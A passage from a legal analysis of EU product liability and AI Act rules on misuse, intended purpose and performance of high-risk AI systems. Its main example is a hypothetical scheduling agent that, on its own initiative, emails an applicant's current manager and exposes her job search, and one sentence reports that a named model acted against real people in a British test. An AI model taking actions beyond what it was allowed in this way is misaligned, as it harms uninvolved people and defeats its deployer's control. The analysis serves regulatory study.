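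The doctor's share of the blame would not reduce what the company owes the patient, because under the directive a manufacturer remains fully liable even when a third party's conduct contributed to the damage. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from that person. In the Benavides case, by contrast, Tesla's share of the compensation was 33%. Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot exclude its liability by contract, so a usage policy that forbids the use is at most one of the circumstances a court considers.

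A court must presume that a product is defective if it fails mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 9 of the AI Act applies, a patient could try to invoke this presumption by showing that the provider failed to deal with foreseeable misuse. A victim of the photo editor might try the same with Article 5, since the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, but no court has decided whether the Article 5 ban counts as such a requirement.

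The directive does little for rejected job applicants. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. An applicant whom the ranking tool treated unfairly would need to use equality or data-protection law, and would often have to sue the employer. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so someone harmed by a hobbyist's software may have nobody to claim from.

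### When a system departs from its task on its own

All these rules on misuse assume that a person did something with the product. Suppose the ranking company adds an agent that arranges interviews. An employer asks it to find out when a shortlisted applicant could start. To check her notice period, the agent emails her current manager, who didn't know she was looking for another job.

The agent's email to the manager was outside its intended purpose, because the company never intended the agent to contact managers. The email also doesn't fit the definition of foreseeable misuse well. Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines such misuse as a kind of "use", but the employer followed the instructions and nobody used the agent to write to the manager.

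The email is most convincingly read as a risk of intended use. Article 9 requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that a high-risk system can pose "when used in accordance with its intended purpose", and the employer was using the agent for that purpose when it went wrong. The company would then have to assess the risk before sale and reduce it, perhaps by letting the agent write only to addresses that the applicant has supplied. It could not easily avoid this duty by calling the agent a separate product, because under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, linked agents are assessed together when their actions serve a high-risk purpose.

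Whether a provider could have foreseen this particular email depends on how precisely one describes the risk. Few people would predict a message about a notice period, but it is easy to predict that an agent with an email account may contact somebody it shouldn't, especially since Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during its British test. Machinery makers likewise don't have to foresee the exact injury a worker will suffer.

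Some departures would also qualify as misuse because the definition includes interaction with other systems. It might apply, for example, if another company's agent had requested the applicant's employment history and the scheduling agent had obtained it from her manager. But it would be odd if the company's duty depended on whether another system had prompted the mistake.

The company could instead treat the email as a performance failure. Article 15 requires consistent performance and robustness against errors, and an agent that contacts outsiders is performing its task badly. This reading helps with testing because the company can count the runs in which the agent writes to anyone not on a permitted list. It works less well when the agent completes its task. The agent found out the applicant's notice period, so it would have passed a test that scored only the answer.

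ISO 21448 avoids much of this difficulty because it covers functional insufficiencies as well as misuse. An engineer who follows it can analyse why a car brakes for a shadow without first deciding whether anyone misused the car. Article 5(1a) also avoids the difficulty because its test for providers concerns a foreseeable "outcome". If the photo editor undressed people when a user had asked only for a new background, the vendor would still need adequate safeguards.

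The new Product Liability Directive is clearer than the AI Act on this point. According to one of its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The applicant would gain little from this if her manager dismissed her, because the directive does not cover lost wages on their own.

Article 9 does not apply to a general assistant that is not high-risk, and the rules for the most capable models treat loss of control mainly as a severe, large-scale danger. A misdirected email is far below that level. For high-risk systems, the Commission could settle the matter without new legislation. The Act already requires it to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, where it could confirm in one sentence that the risks of intended use include those created by what a system does on its own initiative while someone is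 using it correctly.
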